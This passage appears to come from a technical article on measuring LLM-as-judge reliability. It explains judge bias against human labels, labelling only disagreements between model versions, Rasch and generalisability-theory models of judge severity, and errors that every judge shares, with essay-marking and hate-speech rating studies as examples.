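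Relying on a judge without human labels can give much worse results than paying for the labels. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and researchers use its answers as the key. Model A answers the same 80 correctly and 5 more, while model B answers the same 80 and 15 more. Each model loses points only on the extra questions it got right, so A scores 95 and B scores 85, although B is better. Dorner and colleagues also showed that if researchers know only that a judge grades every model's answers correctly 85% of the time, they can be sure which of two models is better only if the models' true scores differ by more than 30 points.

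One way around the limit is to choose which answers people label. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) tests whether a new version of a model is worse than the old one. When both versions give the same answer, the difference between them is zero whether or not the answer is correct, so nobody has to label it. If they agree on 900 of 1,000 questions, people need to label at most 100. A judge can help choose which disagreements to label first. A poor judge may waste labels but can't invalidate the result, because every disagreement has a known chance of being selected.

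This doesn't contradict the limit, because it measures the difference between two versions, not either version's score. It also saves few labels when the versions rarely give the same answer, as with long written reports. Dorner and colleagues tried a different sampling method, dividing the questions into groups and correcting the judge separately in each. For the strongest models, this rarely cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

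### Treating judges as examiners

Exam boards have long had to combine marks from examiners who differ in strictness, often without knowing the correct mark for any script. Many-facet Rasch models, introduced earlier for ratings of summaries, can be applied to a benchmark with several pass-or-fail judges:

log-odds of a pass = ability of the subject − difficulty of the item − severity of the judge

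The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of passing and the chance of failing. Software finds the abilities, difficulties and severities that together best fit all the verdicts. If one judge fails answers that the other judges pass, and does so for every subject, its estimated severity rises. A subject's estimated ability falls if every judge fails its answers.

A judge of constant severity lowers some subjects' scores more than others'. If a subject's ability exceeds an item's difficulty by 1, the subject has a 73% chance of passing with a judge of severity 0 and a 50% chance with a judge of severity 1. For a stronger subject, whose ability exceeds the difficulty by 3, the chances are 95% and 88%. The stricter judge lowers the first subject's score by 23 points and the second's by 7, but a Rasch model can explain both drops with a single severity.

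In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Each model marked every essay three times. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than the human graders did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. The usual check on judges, correlation with human scores, didn't reveal this 219-point gap because all 12 models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56.

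Changing versions within one model family also had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, so a school that switched versions could have recorded a sharp decline in writing even if the essays were no different. Calibrating each version on 100 essays with human scores reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average. But the same kind of calibration reduced the judges' typical error on individual essays only from 191 to 160 points, because it corrected each judge's average severity but not its disagreements with the human scores on particular essays.

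*Generalisability theory* is the method that Anand used to divide the variation in marks between systems, items and judges. It also predicts how reliable another design would be. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applied it to human and AI marking of an exam in Chinese language and culture. Sunkavalli's results for the Brazilian essays were:

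| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Average severity of each judge | 16.7% |
| Judges' different reactions to particular essays | 14.3% |
| Repeated marking by the same judge | 7.8% |
| Differences between topics | 3.5% |
| Judges' different reactions to topics | 1.0% |

Adding judges helps more than collecting extra marks from one judge. Based on the published variances, a single mark from one judge would typically differ by 98 points from the average mark of all similar judges. Averaging four marks from the same judge would reduce this difference to 91 points, and averaging one mark from each of four judges would reduce it to 49.

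Both methods need judges to grade some of the same work. Otherwise, low scores could mean either a weak system or a severe judge. Rasch models can work with partial overlap, as long as shared systems or items connect all the judges. Measuring interactions takes more data, and the simplest design has every judge grade every system on the same items. Anand also repeated each verdict three times, because a single verdict mixes random noise with a judge's particular reaction to one system's answer to one question.

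If a judge's severity changes with the subject or item, the simple Rasch model is wrong, but researchers can detect this from the shared data. *Rating the Raters* had nine models answer ten questions about each social media comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. When the researchers allowed each model a different severity on each question, 30 of the 90 adjustments were statistically significant. In Sunkavalli's study, judges were especially severe on good essays in two of four English writing tasks, but this reversed in another. Subtracting the same number of points from every essay would therefore be unfair to some writers.

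### Errors that every judge shares

Neither method can detect an error that all the judges make in the same way. If every judge passes the same convincing but wrong answer, a Rasch model will overestimate the subject's ability or underestimate the item's difficulty. In generalisability theory, the undeserved marks are counted as part of the subject's own score. Adding more judges with the same weakness only makes the wrong estimate more precise.

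The Brazilian essays show how large a shared error can be. Eleven of the 12 judges were harsher than the human graders, and the average across all 12 was 88 points below the human scores. Without the human scores, Sunkavalli could still have measured the 219-point gap between the most lenient and most severe judges, but not how far the whole panel was from human standards. On all four English tasks, all 11 judges tested gave lower marks than trained human examiners. Averaged over the tasks, the difference was between 12% and 31% of the scale, while the two human examiners differed by about 1%.

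An error that judges share can also change as they improve. In *Rating the Raters*, all nine models labelled comments as hateful more readily than the median human did. Across a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones did so less readily (a correlation of 0.52 between capability and strictness about what counts as hateful). A website that upgraded all its AI raters could record a fall in hate speech even if the comments were no less hateful. It could not find the cause by fitting a Rasch model to the new raters alone, but it could by comparing the old and new raters with the same human labels.

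Human labels can expose shared errors only if the people who provide them don't make the same mistakes. The Brazilian scores came from websites that mark practice essays, and there was no record of who marked each one, so Sunkavalli treated the scores as a reference point, not the truth. People may also favour long answers, which would help explain why Chen and colleagues could predict many human votes from surface features alone. If judges favour long answers too, correcting the judges to match the people will leave that bias in the score.
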